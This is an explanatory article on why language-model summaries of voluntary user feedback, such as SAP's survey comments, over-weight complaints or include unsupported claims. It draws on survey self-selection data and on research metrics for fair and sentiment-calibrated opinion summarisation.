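# Why AI summaries of voluntary user feedback over-weight complaints and include unsupported claims

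## The task and the failures reported at SAP

Companies, app stores and public agencies invite users to comment on products and services, and can receive thousands of comments. This feedback is voluntary, so it comes from people who chose to write rather than from a random sample of users. Because reading it all takes a long time, many organisations now ask a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to summarise it. Apple does this for reviews in its App Store. At SAP, a German business software company, a team that measures how people experience the company's products uses a large language model to summarise survey comments, and the summaries go into quarterly and yearly reports for management.

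In *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback*, that team (Loop, Bertram and colleagues, 2026) reported that its first summaries gave too much weight to negative statements, changed in style from one run to the next, and often contained statements that the comments did not support.

### How a language model writes a summary

A large language model is a neural network that calculates which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next in a text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for", where the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The program picks one of these, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again on the longer text, repeating this a few hundred times to produce a paragraph.

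The prompt is the text a user supplies at the start. Developers give most models extra training on instructions paired with suitable responses, so "Summarise these comments" leads to something like a summary rather than more comments. In the simplest set-up, the prompt is an instruction followed by all the comments. Each new token then depends on the instruction, the comments and the summary so far.

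No step in this loop counts opinions. If a summary opens with "Many users find", the model chose "many" because it was a probable next word, given the comments and the model's training. The network may well roughly represent how common a view is (it would be odd if forty complaints about slow loading had no more effect than one), but nothing forces the wording to match an actual count. A model can write out a tally if prompted to, and a model with programming tools can count with a script, but a plain request for a summary doesn't require either.

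*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models count when asked to. The researchers put large numbers of short texts, such as app reviews, headlines and text messages, into a single prompt. They then asked which category was most common or how many texts belonged to it, and some questions also involved dates or particular users. A numerical answer that was off by *d* scored 0.75 to the power *d*, so being off by one scored 0.75 and being off by five scored about 0.24. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 86% on prompts of 8,000 tokens and 46% on prompts of 128,000. The app reviews average 49 tokens each, so prompts of those lengths would hold roughly 150 and 2,500 reviews. When the researchers labelled every text with its correct category, the scores of the four models they tried rose by between 0.8 and 10.9 points, so the main difficulty was evidently adding up the texts rather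 than categorising them.

Later models do better, though not perfectly. *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, on fifty of the 128,000-token problems. The model scored 64% when it read the prompt directly, and between 70% and 86% in four software setups that let it search the text, run code or work through the material in pieces. The best setup, which kept the text in files and let the model use scripts, cost about a third as much as direct reading. With only fifty problems, each score could easily be off by ten points, but all four setups beat direct reading.

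For a product with a few hundred comments, then, poor counting probably doesn't fully explain the problem. A good 2025 model could have made a fair attempt at the numbers if the prompt had included an instruction to give them.

To count opinions, a model must also decide which comments express the same one, and models seem to err towards counting too many. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from arguments on disputed topics, tests whether models can state how many distinct opinions a passage contains. The paper examines 47 passages that all twelve tested models got wrong. Of the 564 wrong answers, 71.5% were too high, typically because a model mistook a rewording for a new opinion. One passage contained eight statements but only four distinct opinions. These were the hardest passages, so the percentage shows the direction of the errors but not how often they happen. If models make the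 same mistake with user feedback, they might count ten people's descriptions of one login fault as several different complaints.

### Why a pile of opinions is not a document

Someone summarising a news article can rely on its author to have chosen the main points and presumably to have tried not to contradict them. Nobody has done this for a set of user comments, where one person may find the search function quick, another may find it slow, and both may be right about their own experience.

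Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* that condensing works when the sources broadly agree, but when they conflict, the summarising process imposes any coherence the summary has. Such conflict is common. In their collection of film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, about 40% of films had critics taking opposite positions on at least one aspect, such as plot or pacing, according to a classification by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

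Frequency also matters in feedback in a way it does not in a single article, which may mention its most important fact only once. The sentence "users report slow loading" fits whether one commenter in five hundred reports the fault or three hundred do, though the complaint is far more common in the second case. Malon (2023), in *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization*, therefore scored summaries of Amazon reviews by counting how many reviews were consistent with each statement. A human-written summary scored only slightly better than extracts picked at random from the reviews, while a summary from a program that chose extracts to maximise the score scored twice as high as the human-written one.

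DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, offered a more formal standard. Give each of *n* reviews a number *z* for its sentiment, from hostile to warm. The sentiment of the summary should then match a weighted average of those numbers:

*z*(summary) ≈ (1/*n*) × (*a*₁*z*₁ + *a*₂*z*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*z*ₙ)

where each *a* is the weight given to one review. It should also move when the mix moves, so that taking out most of the negative reviews yields a noticeably warmer summary. An average has an obvious gap, since a film that half the critics love and half hate can get the same number as one that leaves everybody lukewarm. DeYoung and colleagues accordingly wanted a summary of mixed reviews to convey the disagreement as well.

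Their results are dated, since the newest model they tested was the 2023 version of GPT-4. Across films, the sentiment of GPT-4's summaries followed the share of favourable reviews more closely than the sentiment of summaries by Rotten Tomatoes staff did (a correlation of 0.90 against 0.84). Yet they concluded that even the best models reacted too little to changes in the ratio of positive to negative reviews, and too much to changes in the order of the reviews.

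Researchers who study this task mostly worry about the loss of minority views. Aghaebe and colleagues describe a tendency, especially in systems built on language models, to smooth over disagreement and favour the majority. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) cites earlier work on the same tendency as one reason not to give a model every opinion at once. SAP's concern was specifically that summaries gave too much weight to negative statements. If most of the comments were complaints, the summaries may have leaned negative because they favoured the majority. If complaints were the minority, the cause was something else.

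### What the SAP team tried

Managers wanted to know what users thought of each product, but they were not going to read hundreds of comments to find out. The team's earlier paper, *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (Bertram, Hollender and colleagues, 2025), suggested that tools like GPT-4 could save time by summarising and categorising a vast number of comments.

The first attempt used one prompt per product, which requested a general summary of all the comments. Loop and colleagues call the output biased and inconsistent. It over-weighted negative statements, giving complaints a larger share of the summary than they should have had, though Loop and colleagues do not specify what the right share would be. The style varied across runs, which makes quarterly reports harder to compare because a reader can't easily tell whether the users have changed or only the phrasing.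 The summaries also often included unsupported claims, which the comments did not back up as worded.

The paper mentions two ways in which statements were wrong. Some put too much weight on a single comment, and others were hallucinations, meaning content that the model made up. Searching the comments can expose a hallucinated request, because it has no source, but can miss an over-weighted one. If one person in three hundred asked for a dark colour scheme, the sentence "users want a dark colour scheme" has a source but is still misleading.

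Next the team had the model write separate positive and negative parts. This was meant to help, but it made some things worse. The topics came in a different order in each part, so praise and criticism of the same feature could be far apart, and readers had to hunt for the matching passage. Worse, the parts contradicted each other. A summary could state that "many thought the product was user friendly" and later that many thought it was not. Both sentences can be true, but a manager deciding whether to pay for a redesign couldn't tell from them how opinion was divided. If two hundred people commented on ease of use, the two sentences would fit an even split or a split of 150 to 50.

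The positive part was also often almost as long as the negative part, even when negative responses far outnumbered positive ones. Praise now took up too much of the summary, at least relative to the number of comments on each side, whereas complaints had taken up too much under the general prompt. The two headings of equal rank seem to have led the model to write passages of similar length.

The remaining option was to repair the output by hand. Team members looked for each statement in the source comments, deleted those they could not find, and put the rest in a sensible order. This was slow, and sometimes so little was left that somebody had to rewrite the summary. Loop and colleagues concluded that the tool was not making them more efficient. They later began having the model summarise comments already sorted by topic. Apple divides the work in a somewhat similar way, using separate models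 to extract and group the points before another writes the paragraph.

### The authors' explanation, and what is missing

Loop and colleagues think the bias in the first summaries likely has two causes. Voluntary feedback often skews negative. Positive comments are also often vague, such as "It's great", so a model bundles them into one short positive phrase.

A negative skew among the comments means that even a perfectly faithful summary will sound gloomier than the users as a whole would. The skew may have been considerable, as complaints outnumbered praise by more than four to one in an SAP application survey that the same paper analyses. (In their 2025 paper, Bertram and colleagues had described feedback buttons as attracting both very positive and very negative ratings.) The vagueness of praise could distort a summary even if the comments were mostly kind. If thirty of fifty comments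 amount to "love it" and the other twenty each describe a different fault, a summary can cover the thirty with "Users like the product overall" and spend the rest of the paragraph on the faults. The reader then comes away thinking about faults, even though the summary contains nothing invented and leaves nothing out.

This is plausible, but if praise is too thin to fill more than a phrase, it is unclear where the model found material for the long positive section in the second attempt. Some commenters may have mixed specific praise with their complaints, and giving praise its own heading may have drawn that out. Or the model may have padded the section, which would be one source of unsupported claims. Loop and colleagues do not say. Their explanation also doesn't account for the other faults of the first attempt. Skewed or vague comments would not make the style change between runs on the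 same comments, and Loop and colleagues attribute the incorrect statements to a lack of clear guidance about how the model should formulate the summaries.

The paper cannot settle these questions, because its account of the failed attempts contains no measurements. Loop and colleagues write that unsupported statements appeared "often", which could mean one sentence in three or one in thirty, and they do not report how many summaries the team examined. They also do not name the model, and the mention of GPT-4 in the 2025 paper is only an example of what such tools can do. The model's identity matters because the SAP failures may be specific to one model, possibly one that is now several generations old. When Aghaebe and colleagues left it to the model to reconcile conflicting film reviews, GPT-5 and one of the Qwen models did reasonably well, while the quality fell sharply with others.

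The team did not run a controlled comparison either. It changed its prompts while producing real reports, without running competing prompts on the same comments and scoring the results. A small trial could have tested the explanation by keeping the prompt and model fixed, replacing the vague praise with praise as detailed as the complaints, and checking whether the summary still over-weighted complaints.

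## How voluntary comments differ from users' overall satisfaction

The SAP team attributed its gloomy summaries partly to the comments, which often skew negative. Researchers can measure this skew without a language model because many surveys collect a rating with each comment. The team's 2026 paper includes such data from two SAP surveys.

Voluntary comments can differ from users' overall satisfaction in three ways. People who comment may be less happy, or happier, than people who don't. A comment may be harsher than its writer's overall opinion, as when someone who likes a product reports a fault in it. Complaints may also be longer than praise, so that they make up a larger share of the text than of the comments.

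### Who decides to comment

Self-selection bias arises when the decision to comment depends on what a person has to say. A low comment rate does not cause it. If 7% of happy users and 7% of unhappy users comment, the commenters will match users as a whole, apart from chance. Harman, Ellington and colleagues (2015), in *Exploring Qualitative Training Reactions*, make this point about surveys with reported comment rates of 34% to 40%. These rates are low, but the comments are biased only if the people who comment differ in a relevant way from those who don't.

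The size of the distortion follows from simple arithmetic, which Karaman (2021), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, sets out for hotel reviews. For any group of customers, such as the very dissatisfied:

share of reviewers = share of customers × (the group's posting rate ÷ the average posting rate)

Karaman could check this against real behaviour because the hotel group surveyed its guests privately, so it knew their opinions whether or not they posted a review. Among guests the group had not asked for a review, those who privately rated their stay 4 out of 10 or lower made up 5% of survey takers but 10% of those who posted a review. They were therefore about twice as likely to post as the average guest.

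Loop and colleagues report that commenters in both SAP surveys gave significantly lower scores than respondents as a whole, but that the difference was not very large. They do not give the averages. Respondents opened both surveys from a feedback link, so they had already chosen to give feedback before deciding whether to comment. Self-selection affects even the hotel data, since only about 2% of invited guests completed the private survey.

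### SAP's tutorial survey

SAP offers tutorials for its Business Technology Platform, a cloud service on which developers build and run applications. A link in each tutorial opens a survey. Respondents rate five statements, such as that the tutorial was well structured, from 0 to 10, and the average of these ratings is the tutorial's quality score. They also rate how likely they are to recommend the tutorial to a friend or colleague. Under the common Net Promoter Score scheme, respondents who answer 9 or 10 are promoters, 7 or 8 passives, and 0 to 6 detractors.

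The survey has a comment box below the ratings. Its prompt starts with "How could we improve this tutorial?", then asks what other topics people would like to see and invites any additional feedback. About 12% of respondents (548 people) wrote something. Qualtrics, the survey software SAP uses, classified each comment's polarity, meaning how positive or negative it was. The published table covers 539 of these people (the other nine perhaps skipped the recommendation question). The last column below is the number of comments in each row multiplied by their mean length.

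| Polarity of comment | Detractors | Passives | Promoters | Total | Mean length in characters | Share of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 120 | 52 | 154 | 326 | 153 | 76% |
| Mixed | 4 | 7 | 27 | 38 | 253 | 15% |
| Positive | 5 | 13 | 157 | 175 | 35 | 9% |

Of the 539 commenters, 338 (63%) were promoters, yet 326 of the comments (60%) were negative. The two majorities overlap because promoters wrote almost as many negative comments as positive ones. Commenters' quality scores were also more favorable than their comments. People who wrote negative comments gave an average of 7.25 out of 10, compared with 8.60 for mixed comments and 9.40 for positive ones, which works out to about 8.0 across all commenters.

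Negative comments outnumbered positive ones by less than two to one, but because they were longer, they contained about eight times as much text (about 49,900 characters against 6,100). These estimates should be close, since the reconstructed total implies a mean of 122 characters per comment and the paper reports 123. Mixed comments also contain some praise, so praise makes up more than 9% of the text, but it would make up only about 17% even if half of the mixed text were praise.

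Some of the negativity probably comes from the question. People asked how to improve a tutorial tend to name a shortcoming, however much they liked it. The software may add to this because it classifies sentiment using both the question and the answer. Qualtrics' *New Text iQ machine learning models deliver industry leading accuracy* gives the example of a customer who writes only "Service". The software labels this positive as an answer to "What did we do well?" and negative as an answer to "What can we improve?" Similarly, a promoter who asked for a tutorial on another topic could count as a negative commenter without having complained about anything.

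Such requests might belong under "neutral", a label described in Qualtrics' guide *Sentiment Analysis*. But SAP's tables have no neutral row, and Loop and colleagues do not explain what happened to neutral comments. They also do not mention anyone checking the labels in the tutorial survey. Qualtrics puts the average accuracy of its model at around 85%.

### SAP's application survey

The second survey avoids the most obvious of these problems. It opens from a feedback link inside SAP applications, and its comment prompt is neutral ("Please tell us about your experience with", followed by the application's name). An expert checked the automatic labels by hand and corrected any errors. Respondents also rated their overall satisfaction on a five-point scale and said whether the application did what it needed to do and was easy to use, but only 7% left a comment.

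| Polarity of comment | Very dissatisfied | Dissatisfied | Neither | Satisfied | Very satisfied | Total | Mean length in characters | Share of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 893 | 826 | 548 | 539 | 106 | 2,912 | 202 | 75% |
| Mixed | 45 | 66 | 161 | 345 | 135 | 752 | 212 | 20% |
| Positive | 35 | 3 | 15 | 232 | 380 | 665 | 53 | 5% |

Despite the neutral prompt, 67% of the comments were negative and only 15% positive, so a leading question can't be the only reason for negative comments. The wording may still matter, but its effect is hard to separate from other differences between the applications and the tutorials. The people commenting on applications were unhappier than those commenting on tutorials, with 43% dissatisfied or very dissatisfied and 40% satisfied or very satisfied. The products, the rating questions and the checking of labels also differed. To isolate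 the effect of the wording, SAP would have to show two versions of the prompt to random halves of the same users.

All three departures from overall satisfaction seem to occur in this survey. Commenters were somewhat less satisfied than respondents in general. Among the commenters, 43% were dissatisfied, but 67% of comments were negative, and those comments made up 75% of the text. A language model given all the comments in one prompt would read mostly complaints, but its summary would not necessarily devote the same share of space to them.

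The table shows that 35 very dissatisfied people wrote positive comments, but only three dissatisfied people did. This looks odd, and some of the 35 may have clicked the wrong end of the scale. If so, a few of the 106 very satisfied people who wrote negative comments may have made the opposite mistake, but too few to change the overall pattern much.

### Whether a negative comment means an unhappy user

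Loop and colleagues conclude from the tutorial survey that a negative comment does not indicate dissatisfaction. Their main evidence is that 47% of the people who wrote negative comments were promoters and only 37% were detractors. They sensibly explain this by noting that many of the negative comments described a particular problem, such as a slow response or an error code. One bad experience is unlikely to ruin someone's opinion of a product, but people will mention it in the hope that somebody fixes it.

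Patients who give perfect ratings can still write negative comments. In *Perfect ratings with negative comments*, Gallan, Girju and Girju (2017) studied surveys from 56,900 patients at eleven American hospitals. Among patients who gave their hospital room the top score on every item, 52% of the comments about the room were negative; for nurses, the figure was 18%. One patient who had given a perfect overall rating explained, "I didn't want one person to bring down all my ratings."

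A negative comment is evidence that its writer is dissatisfied, but not proof. Detractors made up 37% of the people who wrote negative comments and 3% (five of 175) of those who wrote positive ones. In the application survey, 59% of the people who wrote negative comments were dissatisfied, compared with 6% of those who wrote positive ones.

The significance test that Loop and colleagues ran on the tutorial data does not support the stronger conclusion. They tested only people who wrote negative comments and found no evidence that most of them were promoters. This test does not compare them with people who wrote other kinds of comment. When Loop and colleagues tested the whole table, they found a strong relationship between comment polarity and willingness to recommend.

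The average score of 7.25 for negative commenters is also slightly misleading, because it suggests that they were mildly content. About 46% of them scored the tutorial above 9, so the remaining 54% must have averaged between 4.9 and 5.8. Negative comments evidently came from two groups, one delighted with the tutorial and the other lukewarm or worse.

Loop and colleagues make a more limited claim that is better supported, which is that a high proportion of negative comments should not be taken as a sign of a bad product. In the tutorial survey, 93% of detractors, 72% of passives and 46% of promoters wrote negative comments. If those rates held for another tutorial whose commenters were all promoters, 46% of its comments would still be negative. The negative share would also rise slowly as satisfaction fell. Suppose 80% of commenters were promoters, 10% passives and 10% detractors. About 53%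 of comments would be negative. If promoters then fell to 40%, with 20% passives and 40% detractors, the negative share would rise only to 70%, so a manager relying on the comments alone could easily underestimate the decline.

### Surveys of employees and patients

Researchers found the same tendencies in workplace surveys well before anyone used language models to summarise comments. *A Comment on Employee Surveys Negativity Bias in Open-Ended Responses* (Poncheri, Lindberg and colleagues, 2008) examined a survey of 661 people about their organisation. Relatively dissatisfied employees were more likely to comment, the comments were disproportionately negative, and on most subjects the more negative comments were longer.

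Borg and Zuell (2012), in *Write‐in comments in employee surveys*, found much the same on a larger scale, using a 2004 survey at a multinational IT organisation based in Germany. About 24,000 employees wrote around 75,000 comments on fifteen topics, and a program scored the comments' tone using a specially built dictionary. Around 40% of respondents commented. Employees who were less satisfied with their jobs and less committed to the organisation were more likely to comment, and their comments tended to be longer and more negative.

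Harman and colleagues suggest that because people generally think harder about bad experiences than good ones, satisfied people may have less to write. This would explain why they comment less often and more briefly. It would also fit figures from Culture Amp, a company that runs employee surveys. It reports that its customers' employees are eight times as likely to comment on a statement if they disagree with it, and that negative comments are twice as long as positive ones. However, these are marketing figures, and the company gives no details of how it classified the comments.

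Poncheri and colleagues also found that comments tended to agree with the ratings their writers gave. In SAP's tutorial survey, by contrast, many promoters wrote negative comments. That survey's prompt asked for improvements, which may be one reason for the difference.

They also found very few demographic differences between commenters and other respondents. SAP adjusts its satisfaction scores by raking, which weights respondents so that the sample's known characteristics match those of the user population. Weights based on demographics would do little to correct for self-selection in the comments if commenters differ from other respondents mainly in how satisfied they are. In any case, SAP's summary prompts contain the comments and their topics but no weights.

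Voluntary comments are not always mostly negative. In the hospital surveys, 54% of patients left at least one comment, a far higher rate than at SAP, and 48% of the comments were positive while 30% were negative. But negative comments averaged 106 characters and positive ones 59, so negative comments made up about 40% of the text and positive ones about 35%. Whether patients appear to have written more praise or more criticism therefore depends on whether one counts comments or characters.

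The balance of praise and criticism depends partly on how the form is designed. Bertram and colleagues recommend two comment boxes, one for what people liked and another for what should be improved, because a single request for criticism gives a biased impression. Culture Amp reports much higher participation when employers ask an open question such as "What's one thing we're doing great here?" than when they only allow comments on ratings. Two boxes should bring in praise that people would otherwise not have written, but they also make the ratio of praise to criticism harder to interpret, since someone with a strong complaint and little enthusiasm may still write something polite in the first box.

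### Product reviews lean towards praise

Public product reviews, by contrast, usually skew positive. On a typical shopping site, most ratings are five stars, a smaller group are one star, and few fall in between, so a chart of the ratings looks roughly like the letter J. In *The polarity of online reviews*, Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020) collected more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and found that on most platforms the reviews clustered at the extremes, mostly at the positive end.

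Self-selection affects reviews at two points, when people choose what to buy and when they decide whether to write a review. People tend to buy things they expect to like, so potential reviewers are already inclined to be positive. Those who then find the product merely adequate often don't bother to write. To test the effect of this second choice, Schoenmueller and colleagues had some people review the last product they had experienced and let others pick which product to review. Those who picked wrote more extreme reviews. On Yelp, a site for reviewing local businesses, 57% of infrequent reviewers' ratings were one or five stars, compared with 36% of frequent reviewers' ratings of the same restaurants.

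People are probably less favourably disposed towards business software than towards products they buy for themselves. Many people use an SAP application because their employer chose it, and they cannot easily switch to a competitor. Its potential commenters therefore include people who would never have bought it, whereas reviews of a novel or a pair of headphones would not include such people.

It is less clear whether satisfied or dissatisfied customers are more likely to write reviews. According to Columbia Business School's press summary *Why online reviews are mainly positive*, people with favourable opinions are much more likely to submit one. But Karaman found that, without being asked, extremely dissatisfied hotel guests were more likely to post than extremely satisfied ones. Even so, the public ratings were higher on average than the private ones.

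Some guests, however, rated their hotel higher in public than in private. A private rating of 2 out of 10 corresponded to one star, but 40% of the unprompted reviewers who had given that rating posted two stars or more. They could see the hotel's existing average as they wrote. The hotel group invited other guests to post straight after the survey, without showing them the average, and only 4% of them raised their rating in this way. Karaman concludes that reviewers adjust towards the ratings already on display, a pressure that a private feedback form does not create.

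The invitations went to a random quarter of survey takers, so their effect is fairly easy to establish. They raised participation most among guests with middling experiences, and the spread of ratings moved closer to the private survey's. The average rating did not become more accurate, however, because invited and uninvited reviews overstated it equally.

How an organisation collects feedback therefore affects how extreme the comments are and whether they lean positive or negative. Bertram and colleagues warn that pop-up requests can irritate people into giving bad ratings, and that differences between channels may reflect the method of collection rather than the product. If a company replaced its pop-ups with an e-mail survey, the share of complaints might well fall without any change to the software. A summary comparing feedback from before and after the switch could then wrongly report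 that the software had improved.

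## What counts as over-weighting, and how it is measured

Suppose a language model summarises the comments from SAP's tutorial survey, and 75% of the summary is criticism. Whether this is too negative depends on what the summary should match.

| Baseline | Figure from the tutorial survey | Verdict on a summary that is 75% negative |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | 76% is in negative comments | About right |
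| Comments | 60% are negative | Too negative by 15 percentage points |
| Commenters | 24% are detractors, 63% promoters | Badly misleading about satisfaction |

The summary matches the comments only approximately, because mixed comments also contain some criticism, and counting it would show the summary to be slightly too positive. The summary would probably look more negative when compared with all users than with commenters, who gave lower scores than respondents as a whole.

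The right baseline depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who wants to know what people wrote about could reasonably count comments. Measuring by amount of text is harder to defend, since it would give the average complaint over four times the weight of the average compliment. A manager who wants to know whether users are happy needs the commenters' ratings, or preferably those of all respondents. The SAP team's statement that its first summaries over-weighted complaints could be true on one of these baselines and false on another.

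### Polarity distance

One way to measure over-weighting is to give the comments and the summary a polarity score each and compare the two. Lei, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Polarity Calibration for Opinion Summarization*, trained a classifier on Amazon reviews to estimate the probability that a sentence is positive, from 0 to 1. They averaged these probabilities over all the sentences in a product's reviews, and did the same for the summary. The polarity distance is the gap between the two averages. For *N* products, there are two common ways to combine the gaps:

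mean absolute error (MAE) = (1/*N*) × Σ |summary polarity − source polarity|

root mean squared error (RMSE) = √[(1/*N*) × Σ (summary polarity − source polarity)²]

RMSE penalises large gaps more heavily. With gaps of 0.1 and 0.3, the MAE is 0.20 and the RMSE about 0.22.

This method averages over sentences, so a long complaint counts for more than a short compliment. Its baseline is therefore close to the share of text taken up by complaints and by praise, and the 75% negative summary of the tutorial comments would show little over-weighting against it.

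Both formulas also ignore the direction of the error. A program whose summaries are always 0.2 too negative gets the same score as one whose summaries are 0.2 too negative half the time and 0.2 too positive the other half. Averaging the signed gaps would distinguish the two, but it can miss summaries that flatten the tone of the feedback. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) describes how summaries become flatter as a model undergoes reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of training that rewards the outputs people prefer. The model may replace a phrase like "deeply concerning" with a neutral statement of fact. Summaries of scathing comments are then too positive and summaries of glowing comments too negative, so the signed gaps can cancel out.

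The classifier makes mistakes too. In *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (2026), each of the language models tested on French product reviews mistook between 14 and 21 positive reviews for negative ones. Between 67% and 79% of these contained words such as "mais" (but) or "problème", typically because a satisfied reviewer had mentioned a specific issue. A classifier that often makes this mistake will overstate how negative the comments are, so an overly negative summary will seem accurate.

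Lei and colleagues applied the measure to AmaSum, a collection of Amazon reviews. Their test covered 200 products with up to 100 reviews each.

| Summaries | RMSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.179 | 0.141 |
| Lei and colleagues' calibrated model | 0.182 | 0.153 |
| GPT-4 | 0.201 | 0.175 |
| The same model before calibration | 0.215 | 0.178 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.227 | 0.188 |
| CopyCat, a 2020 summariser | 0.326 | 0.291 |

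These older summarisers tended to amplify the majority view. When most customers liked a product, the summary was often more positive than the reviews and left out the complaints.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested summaries of 300 opinions on each of ten topics, and also found that minority opinions scored lower on how well the summary represented them. The gap between minority and other opinions was 34 times the gap for randomly chosen opinions. Randomly chosen opinions should show almost no gap, so this multiple is better evidence that the effect is real than that it is large.

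To correct the amplification, Lei and colleagues first trained a small open model, Flan-T5-large, to imitate human-written summaries. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes summaries, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. The score had three parts:

reward = *α* × polarity reward + *β* × content reward + *γ* × language reward

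The polarity reward is the negative of the polarity distance, so a smaller distance gives a higher reward. The content reward measures how similar the summary's meaning is to that of the reviews, and the language reward is the estimated probability that the summary is grammatical. The weights *α*, *β* and *γ* set how much each reward counts.

The other two rewards were necessary. With the polarity reward alone, the RMSE fell to 0.155, lower than for the human-written summaries, but the content got worse. Word overlap with the human-written summaries, on a scale of 0 to 100, dropped from 29.2 to 25.2. With all three rewards, it was 28.4. A model can evidently learn to match the tone of the reviews while losing some of their content, and polarity distance would not detect that loss.

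The human figure of 0.179 is not a very good target either. The human summaries came from professional review websites and consisted of a verdict, pros and cons. Their writers were presumably judging the product rather than trying to reflect how these customers felt. The gain from calibration does seem real, though, since four specialists who compared the summaries by hand also found the least polarity bias in the calibrated model's.

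### Proportional and equal coverage

Other measures are based on how much of each side's material gets into the summary. In *Fairness for Whom?*, Shandilya, Dash and colleagues (2021) describe two standards for summaries made up of selected posts. Equal representation requires the same number of posts from each group, and proportional representation requires each group to have the same share of the summary as of the source.

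Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, extended these ideas to summaries that a model writes in its own words. They estimate how much of the summary comes from each group's text. A user can then ask for proportional shares, equal shares or any other target. For the proportional version, which they used in their experiments, a group is under-represented if

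share of summary < *τ* × share of source

where *τ* is a tolerance between 0 and 1, usually set at 0.8. They measure the share of the source in tokens, so their baseline is again the amount of text.

Whether the baseline is praise's share of the text or its share of the comments can decide whether a summary passes. Excluding mixed comments, praise makes up 11% of the text in SAP's tutorial survey but 35% of the comments. At a tolerance of 0.8, praise must therefore make up at least 9% of the summary on the text baseline and 28% on the comment baseline. A summary that is 75% criticism and 25% praise passes on the text baseline but fails on the comment baseline.

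In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-4 under-represented at least one group in 74% of its summaries of Amazon reviews. The test was strict because it divided reviews into five groups by star rating and used only eight reviews per product. *REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) used two groups, split 50/50, 75/25 or 25/75, in sets of eight product reviews and sets of thirty political tweets. In one of these two tasks, five models, including GPT-4o, under-represented one group in 55% to 58% of their summaries when given a plain prompt.

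Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, object that proportional shares reward repetition. If most of a hotel's guests praise the view, a proportional summary may have to praise it several times. Their alternative, Equal Coverage, requires that positive and negative comments have the same chance of being reflected in the summary. For each comment and each summary sentence, a program estimates the probability that the comment supports the sentence. A group's coverage is the average of these probabilities over all its comments and all the sentences. For *K* groups, the score is

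Equal Coverage = (1/*K*) × Σ |coverage of the group − coverage of all comments|

and zero is perfect. Equal coverage does not mean equal space. Take the earlier example of thirty people who write "love it" and twenty who each report a different fault.

- A summary has one sentence of praise and one sentence for each of the twenty faults. Every comment supports exactly one of the 21 sentences, so both groups have a coverage of 1/21 and the score is a perfect zero. Yet 95% of the sentences are complaints, while 60% of the comments are praise.
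- A shorter summary has the sentence of praise and only five of the faults. The coverage of praise is 1/6, or about 0.17, but that of complaints is only about 0.04, because fifteen of the faults are missing. By this measure the summary favours praise, even though five of its six sentences are complaints.

By the standard of proportional coverage, both summaries are far too negative. If the model at SAP merely combined vague praise into a short phrase, the summaries over-weighted complaints relative to the number of comments, but they may have been fair or even too positive by the standard of equal coverage.

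Human judges often use a simpler version of equal coverage, in which they list the distinct opinions on each side and check what share of each list the summary mentions. This version is easier to explain, but it ignores how common each opinion is, so a summary gets as much credit for mentioning a complaint that one person made as for mentioning one that fifty people made.

Li and colleagues use a second measure, Coverage Parity, to check whether a model's summaries lean the same way across many products. It keeps the sign of each difference and averages over all the products before taking absolute values, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. They tested thirteen models released by 2024 on sets of eight Amazon reviews, with summaries of about 50 words. Most of the models over-represented negative reviews, but the tilt was small. The highest score was 0.022, compared with 0.008 for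 sentences picked at random and 0.141 for sentences picked to be as unfair as possible.

Almost all the models also over-represented whichever sentiment was more common among a product's reviews, much as Lei and colleagues had found. The overall tilt therefore depends on which products are in the test, which is why Li and colleagues balanced their sample. It's unclear how far the results apply to SAP. The Amazon reviews averaged 40 words, with little difference in length between positive and negative ones, so they included little of the very short praise that SAP receives.

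### Fairness training and pruned models

Developers can train a model to improve its coverage. Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, did this with three small open models (Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2), each with seven to nine billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Their method, FairPO, has the model write three summaries of each set of documents. The first covers the full set. For the second, FairPO removes a few documents from the group that the first summary over-represented most. For the third, it instead removes a few from the group that the first summary under-represented most. FairPO then uses the summary with the best Equal Coverage score as the preferred example and the one with the worst score as the rejected example.

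Training then makes the model more likely to write summaries like the preferred ones. It gives extra weight to examples that would counteract the model's overall tilt. These are the results for Amazon reviews, where lower is better:

| Model | Equal Coverage, before and after | Coverage Parity, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 7.95 → 6.87 | 1.89 → 0.42 |
| Mistral | 8.36 → 6.32 | 2.83 → 0.46 |
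| Gemma 2 | 8.32 → 6.18 | 2.48 → 0.44 |

The overall tilt fell by roughly 80%, but the unfairness of individual summaries fell by only 14% to 26%. Most of the imbalance in a typical summary remained, but the errors in different products' summaries cancelled out more. This would help a company that compares hundreds of products but would do little for a manager who reads one summary a quarter.

In a human test on 30 pairs of summaries, judges found FairPO's summary fairer in 18 pairs and the one from a standard training method fairer in 9. The judges were instructed to compare the shares of distinct positive and negative opinions that each summary mentioned. The result therefore confirms that FairPO produces what its designers meant by fairness, but doesn't show that readers would define fairness the same way.

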